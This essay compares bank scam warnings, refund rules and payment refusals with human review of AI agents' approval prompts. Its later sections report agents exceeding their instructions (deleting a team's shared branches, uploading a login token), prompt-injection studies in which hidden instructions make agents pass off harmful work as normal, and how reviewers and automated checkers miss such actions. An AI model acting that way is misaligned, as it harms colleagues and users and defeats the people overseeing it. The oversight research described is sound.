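Firms also reject claims by classing them as civil disputes, which the rule doesn't cover. A builder who takes a deposit and never comes back may be a criminal or may have gone bust. For every £100 of confirmed scam losses, firms rejected another £16 of claims as disputes. Five firms rejected 20% of their claims by value on this ground, while others rejected 2% or less. Differences in how firms record claims may explain some of the gap, but a bank that can't easily blame the customer still has a financial interest in calling the case a dispute. No earlier figures exist, so it is unclear whether firms now do this more often.

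Some payment firms feared that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless, an effect economists call *moral hazard*. One firm complained that people buying expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace no longer had any reason to check the seller. Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers had become less careful. The share of claims from people who had claimed before was rising, but the rise began before the refund rule and didn't speed up after it.

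This is only weak evidence that customers are as careful as before, since firms didn't record refusals for lack of caution before the rule. A better reason to doubt the fear is that only 24% of consumers had heard of the rule in January 2025, and about half of recent victims hadn't tried to get their money back. People are unlikely to take risks because of a refund they don't know about, though that could change as more find out. In the same survey, 53% of people who had already had a refund were confident they would get a refund in future, compared with 25% of people who had never been scammed.

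### What changed in the first year

The Frontier Economics evaluation used monthly data that the regulator required from 23 firms, which together handle 95% of Faster Payments. It also drew on 25 interviews and a voluntary survey. The baseline was April to December 2023. Frontier Economics treated the next nine months as a transition, because firms knew the rule was coming and may have begun to prepare.

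The evaluation counted only scams that victims reported within six months, to allow for late reports. It also adjusted for the summer, when losses usually peak. These adjustments gave the 21% fall, worth £73m a year. Scam losses also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1m sent, so the fall didn't come from people making fewer payments.

Because there was no comparison group, the best evidence that the rule caused some of the fall comes from differences between firms. The table shows how scam losses changed as a share of each firm's payments.

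| Scam payments | Five firms with the highest rates in 2023 | Five firms with the lowest rates in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Received by the firm's accounts | Fell by 52–94% | Fell by up to 23%, or didn't fall |
| Sent by the firm's customers | Fell by 43–88% | Between a 36% fall and a 64% rise |

The firms with the worst rates had the most to lose from compulsory refunds, and they improved most. Some would probably have improved anyway, because a high rate can partly reflect an unusually bad year, and a firm with poor controls has more room to improve. But luck alone is unlikely to explain falls of more than half at all five firms, and the interviews suggest how the rule could have caused them. At one firm, the chief executive led a review of its controls because of the expected refunds. The firm then introduced new detection models, holds and clearer warnings, and its losses were about 50%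 below its forecast.

Firms paid the same total in refunds as before, because they refunded 65% of losses instead of 54% but there were fewer losses to refund. They also spent an extra £44m to £56m a year, mostly on preventing scams. Subtracting this from the £73m fall in losses leaves a net benefit of £17m to £29m a year.

That estimate covers one year and leaves out scams that victims were slow to report, including many false investments. If those fell at the same rate, the benefit would be £18m higher. The estimate also assumes scams would have stayed at their 2023 level without the rule. Frontier Economics thinks they would have grown, partly because criminals now use AI, in which case the rule prevented more than estimated.

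### Scams outside the rule

The rule doesn't cover payments abroad. Losses from personal accounts to international APP scams were fairly steady from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21m in 2023 to £60m in 2025. Most of the people interviewed thought scammers were moving at least partly to payments the rule doesn't cover. British firms had also become stricter about mule accounts, which gave scammers a reason to use foreign ones.

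If the rule caused the whole £39m increase, that increase would cancel most of the benefit. After adding the £18m for late reports and subtracting the £39m, the net effect would be between a loss of £4m and a gain of £8m a year. This estimate is pessimistic because some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

The rule also excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and scam losses through them rose from about £59m in 2023 to £153m in 2025. Subtracting this increase from the 21% fall as well would be wrong, because many firms had already included these scams in the data behind that figure. The growth began before the regulator settled the rule, and losses have dipped slightly since the rule took effect. Scams between two accounts at the same bank, which the rule also excludes, rose from fewer than 2,000 cases to nearly 18,000, but most were small.

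The companies whose services scammers use to find victims don't share the cost of refunds. About 69% of cases start on online platforms, while calls and texts lead to 31% of losses. A social media company could remove a false advert before anyone saw it, but a bank has to persuade each victim separately after she already believes it.

### Who pays for needless interruptions

A bank that must refund customers for scams it misses, but pays little for delaying honest customers, has a financial reason to interrupt too often. Frontier Economics found more questions, holds and frozen accounts, mainly for payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges and for customers who seemed vulnerable or looked like money mules. One stakeholder described payments from shopping websites that took the customer through six to 16 screens. A consumer organisation described a woman who could barely leave home and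 relied on online banking, and warned that freezing such a customer's account can do serious harm.

The number of Faster Payments grew by 12% in the rule's first year, with no sign of a general move away from instant payments. Some customers who first complained about an interruption later said they were glad of it. But the evaluation had no figures for false alarms, so it couldn't estimate the overall burden of interrupting payments.

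The regulator had earlier guessed that friction and delays would cost consumers £6m to £25m a year. Subtracting that from the main estimate of £17m to £29m would leave anything from a loss of £8m to a gain of £23m. Whether the rule is worth its cost could therefore depend on friction, which nobody has measured.

### A couple who fought their own bank

Making a bank pay for scams doesn't automatically give it the right to refuse a payment. The leading British case is the Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). In February 2018 a man phoned Dr Philipp, claiming to work for the FCA and to be investigating fraud at two financial firms. He persuaded Dr Philipp and his wife that they had to move their savings to "safe accounts".

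A police officer visited the couple in March and told them she believed they were being defrauded. They refused to cooperate, on the scammer's advice. The scammer had also made his calls appear to come from the officer's mobile number. Mrs Philipp then went to a Barclays branch twice and sent a total of £700,000 to two companies in the United Arab Emirates. The bank phoned her before each payment, and she confirmed that she wanted to go ahead.

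After a second visit, the police contacted Barclays, which froze the account. Mrs Philipp tried to send another £250,000 three days later. When the bank refused, the couple phoned its fraud department and invented an urgent contract to get the block lifted. The block saved the £250,000, but they accepted that it was a scam only after a third police visit, a week later.

Mrs Philipp sued over the £700,000, arguing that Barclays should have refused those payments as well. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a bank's basic duty is to carry out a customer's instructions promptly if she has the money, without judging "the wisdom or risks of its customer's payment decisions". Earlier cases had required banks to make enquiries when they had reason to suspect that someone acting for a customer, such as a company's director, was stealing from that customer. The court said that the rule in those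 cases protects customers from payments they haven't authorised, and Mrs Philipp had clearly authorised hers.

The court left two ways to change this. A bank and its customer can agree in their contract that the bank may refuse a payment it believes is a scam, and Parliament can decide who bears the loss. The judges thought sharing losses was a question of social policy, which courts are badly placed to settle. They let one smaller claim continue, about whether Barclays had been too slow in trying to recover the money, according to Guildhall Chambers' *Philipp v Barclays Bank plc [2023] UKSC 25* (2023).

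Parliament has since acted, but the new rules on compulsory refunds and longer holds don't cover payments abroad, so they would do little for the Philipps. For payments within Britain, a bank must still obey the customer once any hold ends, unless its contract says otherwise, and may then have to refund her if she was deceived.

### Singapore's restriction orders

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, which took effect on 1 July 2025, gives the decision to the police instead. An officer can order banks to restrict a person's accounts if the officer reasonably believes the person will send money to a scammer, withdraw cash for one or borrow on a scammer's behalf (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act*, 2025). The police consider, among other things, whether the person has already paid the scammer and whether they are still in contact (The Star, *Police can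 freeze bank accounts for scam protection*, 2025).

The law is for people who insist, despite the evidence, that nobody is scamming them. The Star's *Tough love to protect scam victims* (2024) reports that an order covers transfers, cash machines, credit and transactions at a bank counter. The customer therefore can't use another account or take out cash instead, as they could after a single refusal. An order lasts 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, for a total of about six months. The government calls these orders a last resort. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that a minister defended the law with the example of a 64-year-old woman who gave S$400,000 to a supposed lover.

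The police have used the power rarely. They had issued two orders by 21 August 2025, according to Fintech News Singapore, and 12 by 15 February 2026, according to the ministry's *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports 16,821 scams in the first half of 2026, and victims made the transfer themselves in about 81% of them. That is about 13,600 cases, so the orders can hardly have affected the national total.

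Of the 12 orders, nine were still in force in February. The police had lifted one because they no longer thought the person was at risk, and two had reached the six-month limit. Even six months may not be enough for someone who believes she is in love, and the ministry doesn't say whether those two people still believed the scammer when they regained control of their money. It also doesn't say how much money the orders saved.

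People under an order have to ask the police for access to their own money. Ten of the 12 asked to withdraw money for daily expenses, and the police agreed each time. A member of parliament asked about lighter restrictions, such as a limit on transfers that wouldn't affect regular bill payments. The ministry said banks would need major system changes to offer them, and that it wouldn't make this a priority for now.

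### Whose decision is it?

The argument from autonomy is that adults may do what they like with their own money, even if their bank thinks it foolish, such as lending to an unreliable relative or buying shares that may fall. The customer usually knows far more about her life than the bank does. A power to overrule her for her own good could also spread from scams to investments that the bank merely considers unwise. One British payment firm has already limited the value of payments abroad and to cryptocurrency exchanges, which also affects customers who have not been deceived.

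The reply is that a deceived person hasn't really agreed to what is happening. Mrs Philipp wanted to protect her savings, and she agreed to move them to a safe account that didn't exist. When Barclays blocked her third payment, it went against her instruction but helped protect her savings, as she wanted. On this view, the scammer had already interfered with her choice, and the bank was limiting the damage.

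This reply doesn't contradict the Supreme Court, which was deciding whether Mrs Philipp had given the order, not whether she understood what it would do. But the reply is weaker for victims who suspected a scam and paid anyway, as nearly a third of those in CommBank's survey did. Someone who thinks her online boyfriend is probably lying, but would rather risk £500 than lose him, has made a choice that is partly her own.

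In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill thought a passer-by could pull a man back from a bridge known to be unsafe if there was no time to warn him. This wouldn't really violate the man's liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge was only risky, Mill thought the passer-by should warn him and let him decide. A bank considering a refusal has usually warned the customer already and is rarely certain that the payment is a scam.

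### When the bank is wrong

Suppose that Ruth is engaged to a man she met online. She has to send him £20,000 by Friday for the deposit on a flat they plan to share. He is who he says he is, but her bank refuses the payment because it is large, the payee is new and the couple met online. Ruth insists and gets angry, but the bank still refuses, and she loses the flat.

Ruth's consent was sound, so the argument about deception doesn't justify what the bank did. It seemed to apply only because the bank treated its suspicion as a fact. Ruth's insistence couldn't settle the matter, because a victim of a romance scam would have said much the same. The argument from autonomy is right about Ruth, but following it would also have let the Philipps send their last £250,000.

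In Britain, the bank would have broken its duty to Ruth unless her contract allowed the refusal. Bell Gully's *UK Supreme Court delivers milestone judgment on a bank’s duty* notes that the court cited a New Zealand case in which even reasonable concern about legal liability didn't excuse a bank for refusing to pay. In Singapore, if the police made the same mistake and issued a restriction order, Ruth could appeal to the Commissioner of Police. The order would stay in force during the appeal and the Commissioner's decision would be final, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Framework for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025 in force*.

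In September 2026, Singapore's parliament debated a law that lets the police have scam-linked accounts disabled. CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026) reports that members raised a similar worry, asking about innocent people whose accounts might be suspended by mistake.

A refusal is easiest to defend when the evidence doesn't depend on how the customer behaves. In the Philipps' case, the police had a wider investigation and information about the account. Ruth's bank had only a pattern that fits many honest couples. It could have asked for something hard for a scammer to fake, such as the estate agent's number, which staff could look up themselves. Someone other than the person who refused the payment could then have reviewed the decision before Friday.

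Blocking only the suspicious payee would also have been less disruptive for Ruth than restricting all her accounts. But a narrow block is easier to get around. The Philipps' scammer, for example, could have supplied a third company's account.

The bank could instead let Ruth pay if she signed a statement accepting the risk. That would respect her choice, but Mr A would have signed too, because his caller would have told him to. If the signature also cancelled his right to a refund, the bank would return to the position in the top row of the first table and save money whenever a victim signed.

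It would be fairer to make the bank pay for both kinds of mistake. British banks refund many of the victims they fail to stop, but they owe an honest customer little for a needless delay. If Ruth's bank also had to compensate her for the lost flat, it would have a financial reason to look for evidence that her fiancé was real.

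## How people review the actions of AI agents

When a bank refuses a payment, it stops an action somebody else wants to take. People who use AI agents now have a similar job, because many agents ask for permission before they run a command, edit a file or buy something. The request is an *approval prompt*, and the person who answers it is the *reviewer*. Like the bank, the reviewer has to spot a rare harmful action among many harmless ones. But she sees the prompt much as Joan saw the bank's warning, as a box on the screen between her and something she wants done.

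### One approval prompt

Priya, an invented programmer, runs a shop's website with four colleagues. They keep their code on a shared server, where each unfinished piece of work has its own *branch*, a separate version they can change without affecting the live site. Dozens of old branches have piled up, so Priya asks her coding agent to "clean up old branches".

The agent lists the branches, selects those whose names match a pattern and proposes a command that would delete 14 of them from the server. It then waits, and Priya sees the command and the agent's one-line description, "Remove stale branches".

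She can read the 14 names and, if she knows the syntax, see that the command affects the shared server and not just her laptop. The prompt doesn't show whether a colleague still needs one of the branches. To find out, she would have to look up when each one last changed or ask her colleagues, which could take longer than the rest of the job.

If Priya allows the command, it runs at once and a colleague may lose a week's work. If she picks "allow, and don't ask again", it also runs, and later commands of the same type will run without a prompt. If she refuses, the branches stay where they are, and she can tell the agent to delete only the copies on her laptop.

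Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has had similar incidents. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one agent that deleted branches from a shared server after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. The company blames overeagerness, meaning that the agents tried to help but went further than the user intended.

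A prompt gives the reviewer control only if it comes before the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks after doing something irreversible. The reviewer also needs what *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls "an independent basis for judgment", meaning evidence other than the agent's own account. Priya has the names of the branches but little other evidence unless she looks for it.

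Some agents ask for confirmation only before certain actions. OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser, asks before actions with real-world consequences, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). On sensitive sites such as email, the user has to watch it work, and it declines some risky tasks.

Approval prompts are also only one part of supervision. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it work and checked the result. Someone who approves prompts quickly may be checking the work at another stage.

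### What users approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post gave 93%, but the company doesn't say whether the two figures cover the same users and actions, so they don't establish a trend.

Both figures leave out the prompts that users have switched off. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

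Users give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. Blockchain News reports figures from a separate Anthropic study, published in February 2026. New users let the agent take every action without their approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to more than 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many had apparently stopped approving each step in advance and intervened when something looked wrong.

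Growing trust may not explain the whole change. By default, Claude Code then asked about each action, so some users may simply have changed the setting to suit them, as Anthropic notes in text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who disliked working with an agent had also probably stopped long before their 750th session.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of AI agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading files that contain passwords to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services.

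Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a gap that chance could easily explain. This matters because reading the finished code won't reveal every harmful action. For example, Priya's agent could delete a colleague's branch and then write perfect code for her.

These answers describe what developers think they do, and "often" can mean different things to different people. The sample also isn't representative, since the team recruited through LinkedIn and a paid survey site. The team kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, rushed answers and some apparent bots.

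### Why 97% doesn't prove carelessness

If 20 of every 10,000 prompts proposed something harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of the prompts, refusing only those 20, and someone who never read any would approve 100%. Claude Code users refuse about 300 in 10,000. Those 300 could include all 20 harmful actions or none of them, just as a bank's abandoned payments could include many scams or few.

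Most refusals probably have little to do with danger. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Anthropic argues that many users click through prompts by reflex. Part of its evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual actions. Users may well read plans more carefully, but the two rates would probably differ even if they read everything with equal care, because a plan gives them more to disagree with. For example, a user can reject a safe plan because she prefers another design.

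To measure how carefully people review actions, researchers need to know which proposed actions were harmful. They can insert a harmful action among ordinary ones, then count how many people refuse it and how many harmless actions people refuse, as the tests of scam warnings did. Response times would help too, since one second is enough to read a command that lists files but not one that names 14 branches. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also recommends measuring mental effort and how well people recover from a problem.

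### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic has published a test of this kind. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the commands, so it was possible to recognise them. About 17% of testers refused the command when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. If it didn't, the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

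The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little reason to fear a deletion. A developer whose own files are at risk might do better. Anthropic also published the result while announcing that its automated checker would replace most prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. Still, more than 900 people approved a command they should have refused, and the unrealistic setting is unlikely to explain all of those approvals.

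The company's figures from real work are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated checker. So harmful actions do get past human reviewers outside the laboratory. But an AI model graded the harm, and people who approve manually may do different work from those who don't. The figures also leave out the harmful actions that reviewers refused, so they can't be used to calculate the share that people catch.

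### Believing the agent's account

A reviewer can read everything on the screen and still approve a mistake because she trusts the machine. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking or believing other evidence.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who was using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works in a web browser, to order a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, even though the basket was also on the screen and held only two.

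Twelve employees of a large technology company took part in that study. Working with the agent, they got the pizza order wrong in 1 of 9 attempts and a list of tuna recipes wrong in 5 of 10. When they compared the cost of annual aquarium passes and day tickets for a family, they got it wrong in 10 of 12. The agent displayed a long record of its steps, but participants found it repetitive and tiring to read.

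The team then designed a clearer display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident in the wrong answer. The study was too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. In the team's studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

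*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a larger scale. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed an automatic check in two. In the other two it passed the check but contained a hidden mistake. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

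Participants usually noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 hidden mistakes. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They also spent less time on those tasks, an average of 5.8 minutes compared with 10.8 when they found the mistake. Many seem to have treated the passed check as proof that the code worked.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden mistakes. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though only six of the programmers were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience of using AI agents was not linked to how many mistakes people fixed, so practice at delegating may not make someone better at checking.

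A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the task came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. In ordinary work, hundreds of correct actions may separate one mistake from the next.

### When the agent works for someone else

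An attacker can sometimes take control of an agent by hiding instructions in a document or web page it reads. The agent then presents a harmful result as normal work. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing the best job applicant, with agents they had compromised in this way. Afterwards they asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

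| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| A general notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when the output looked suspicious | 25% |

Even with the interrupting alert, three-quarters of the answers showed no suspicion. The alert helped most where people could easily check the result. In a web-search task, 10% of people who saw the general notice spotted a problem, compared with 50% of those who saw the alert. For travel bookings, the rates were 8% and 15%. These rates are rough because the paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes. The gap between the reminder and the alert may also be due to chance.

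The reminders and alerts also increased trust in the agent among many people who had noticed nothing wrong, who saw the warnings as a sign of a careful system. A green tick beside a payee's name can similarly mislead bank customers.

Supervision looked more effective in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025). Its 22 participants did eight online tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator doing eight others. Each website contained a design meant to manipulate the user, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Participants could pause the recording or reject what the agent did. The paper reports that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its own rates show an improvement in 10, no change in four and a worse result in two.

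Some of the improvement came from the agent, which avoided many of the tricks by itself. Participants also often stopped a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which counted as a success. Because every website was manipulative, the study couldn't show whether participants had become better judges or just more cautious.

More encouragingly, participants in the study almost always examined the agent's action when it explicitly asked them to, for instance before placing an order. They received only a few such requests in about an hour, and each concerned something they understood. Careless approval may therefore depend on the number and content of the requests as much as on the people answering them.

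In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The method of supervision had a clearer effect on how often participants encountered a problematic action than on whether they corrected one once it was visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision centred on a plan. Interviews suggested that participants stepped in when they could recognise that their judgement was needed.

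### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit, and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
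- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use that output, or override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system safely, for instance with a stop button.

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, gives a similar list: knowing the system, seeing what it is doing, having control over it and intervening in time.

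An agent that ranks job applicants, like one in Li and colleagues' experiment, would probably count as high-risk. Priya's coding agent usually wouldn't, so the law would let the agent's maker decide how to design the prompts she sees.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for duties on most high-risk systems, and August 2027 for duties on AI built into products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Without a postponement, the duties on most high-risk systems would already apply.

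The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how much and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make developers less careful, but it clearly wasn't enough to make most of this group review every action closely.

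### The reviewer and the scam victim

| | Scam victim | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Rare among payments | Rare among proposed actions |
| False alarms | Most warnings | Most prompts |
| Immediate aim | Finish the payment | Finish the task |
| Who explains the action | The scammer | The agent |
| Usual state of mind | Often afraid, hopeful or attached to the scammer | Usually calm, sometimes busy or bored |
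| Number of interruptions | Few | Often dozens or hundreds a day |
| Ability to judge | Often knows the purpose, but not who is behind the account | May not understand the command |
| Who bears the loss | The victim, unless someone refunds her | Often an employer, colleagues or customers |

The closest similarity is that Mr C and Priya both hear about the action from the party they should be checking. Mr C's caller explained each of the bank's screens, and Priya's agent describes its own command. Anthropic hid the agent's explanations from its automated checker so that those explanations couldn't lead the checker to a bad decision. In tests, the checker did worse when it could see the agent's messages and the results of the agent's earlier actions. The checker is software, but the people who accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable made a similar mistake.

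However, a scammer lies and adapts to the victim's doubts, while an agent's description is more often incomplete or mistaken. Priya's agent was trying to "remove stale branches", as it said, but it had no information that a colleague was still using one of them. An agent under an attacker's control is closer to the scammer, and Priya may have even less reason to suspect it than to suspect a stranger on the phone, because she chose it and gave it the job.

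Priya can review an agent's actions calmly, which should help her. Unlike some scam victims, she isn't being threatened with arrest, and she can usually leave a prompt open while she asks a colleague. But she may answer a hundred prompts before lunch, more than most bank customers would see in years. If each took a minute to check properly, she would spend an hour and 40 minutes on them and lose much of the time the agent was meant to save.

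Reviewing an agent's actions may also take more skill than checking a payment. Joan doesn't need technical knowledge to ring her builder, but a reviewer may need to know what a command does before she can tell that she should ask someone. In Wu and colleagues' study, 59% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written. People with no programming experience also use coding agents, and a permission prompt may mean almost nothing to them.

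The reviewer also doesn't always bear the consequences of her mistakes. If Priya approves the deletion, a colleague loses the work. She is like a bank that doesn't have to refund victims, because checking takes her time and mainly benefits other people. None of these experiments tested whether reviewers are more careful when the loss is their own. High stakes for other people don't seem to guarantee care, though. In the survey, developers whose systems could cause physical or medical harm reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

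### Which explanations carry over

Of the four reasons victims override a bank's warning, failing to notice it probably applies most to people reviewing an AI agent's actions. In Anthropic's test, reviewers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts.

People reviewing an AI agent's actions probably also mistake warnings for general notices. A prompt about deleting a colleague's work can look exactly like one about deleting a temporary file, so a reviewer may read it and assume that the software always asks. The student who closed the "Beware of fraud" screen reasoned in much the same way.

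The comparison to a scammer coaching a victim only partly fits. An ordinary agent doesn't tell the reviewer to lie or keep her away from other people, but its description of an action can still lead her to accept something she would otherwise have questioned. The comparison fits much better when an attacker controls the agent.

The case of fraud victims who doubt a payment but make it anyway, out of fear, hope or a wish to recover lost money, seems the least relevant to reviewing agents' actions. A reviewer may approve a doubtful action because she is reluctant to abandon two hours of work or wants to go home, but few reviewers are emotionally attached to the agent or desperate to recover their savings.

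A fifth problem is that some reviewers notice the prompt, see that it concerns this particular action and distrust the agent's explanation, but don't know enough to tell whether the command is safe.

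## Designing interruptions for AI actions

A reviewer who can't judge an action needs either useful information in the prompt or someone else to ask. Banks have tried both approaches. An AI agent that pays suppliers can encounter the same kind of fraud that Joan did.

Dan, a hypothetical buyer, works for a furniture maker with six employees. His AI purchasing agent reads invoices, matches them to orders and prepares payments. On Tuesday, a criminal who has broken into the email account of Aldwick Timber, a regular supplier, uses it to tell Dan's company that Aldwick has changed banks. The criminal attaches a real invoice for £18,400 with a new account number. The agent finds the matching order and prepares to pay.

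### A fact the agent didn't supply

The agent tells Dan that the invoice matches the order and that the supplier has new bank details. Both claims are in the documents, but neither shows who owns the account. The bank's name check finds a mismatch because the account belongs to a stranger.

The name has to come from the company's own supplier records. If the agent copies it from the email, the criminal can supply the mule's real name and get a match. The check would also miss an account opened in a name very close to Aldwick's.

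The banking evidence for showing people an independent fact is mixed. Name checks reduced mistaken payments, but nobody has measured how many scams they prevent. Researchers have tested the idea more directly with AI agents. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a document led the agent to copy full invoice records into a file, which it then asked to send to the auditor. The recipient was approved and the file name looked ordinary, so nothing in the request itself revealed the problem.

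| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from the extra facts. The last version joined them into a statement, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". After adjustment, its rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than the log's, but this difference could be due to chance (the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher).

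Participants who saw more detail also refused harmless requests slightly more often. If 20 in 10,000 requests were harmful and the effects stayed the same, the last version of the prompt would stop about 6 more harmful actions than the first and block about 580 more harmless ones. Participants also took twice as long to answer it. Detailed prompts therefore make more sense for a few risky actions than for everything an agent does.

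Who writes the prompt also matters. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when trusted software displayed the actual action. People may respond differently, but Dan's prompt should still take the account number and the name-check result directly from the payment system.

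### Which actions get a prompt

Dan's company could sort the agent's actions into four tiers:

| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Draft an order or match an invoice | The agent goes ahead and keeps a record |
| Pay up to £1,000 to an account the company has paid before | The agent pays, and Dan sees a weekly list |
| Pay more than £1,000 to such an account | Dan approves the payment |
| Add or change a supplier's bank details | Nobody can pay the account until a second person has confirmed it by phone |

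The last tier catches the Aldwick email however convincing it is, because a changed account number triggers the rule. The rule has to apply to the change itself. Otherwise, the agent could save the new details on Tuesday and pay on Friday, and the payment would look like a routine one to a regular supplier.

The phone call is easy to justify. Suppose it costs £15 in staff time and stops 90% of these frauds. By the rule banks can use to decide when to interrupt, calling about an £18,400 payment is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,100. The tiers would still miss a criminal who passed the first phone check as a new supplier and then sent false invoices for £900 each. A monthly limit per supplier would restrict that loss.

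One reason to interrupt people rarely is that most alerts about rare events are false alarms. There is also evidence, mostly from laboratories, that people pay more attention when they see fewer warnings. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer's attention as a budget that each prompt uses up. In that model, adding prompts improves oversight at first and then makes it worse, but Turan hasn't tested this on people.

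An experiment with everyday tasks was less encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

| Who decided when to ask | Prompts per person | Total time | Unrequested actions blocked |
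|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the assistant asked about every action | 18 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| An AI reviewer | 10 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| The participant's own rules, set in advance | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

The AI reviewer flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46% of them. Removing eight needless prompts didn't make people stricter about the rest. However, 18 actions may be too few to cause habituation, and the prompts didn't show that the AI reviewer had flagged these actions. Participants probably agreed with some of the actions they approved, since most were happy for the assistant to call the airport.

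The participants' own rules did worst because most of them left the decision until the action came up. People could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan added some later participants only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully random. Still, the result supports a firm rule for the few actions that matter most, such as "never pay a changed account before someone has phoned the supplier".

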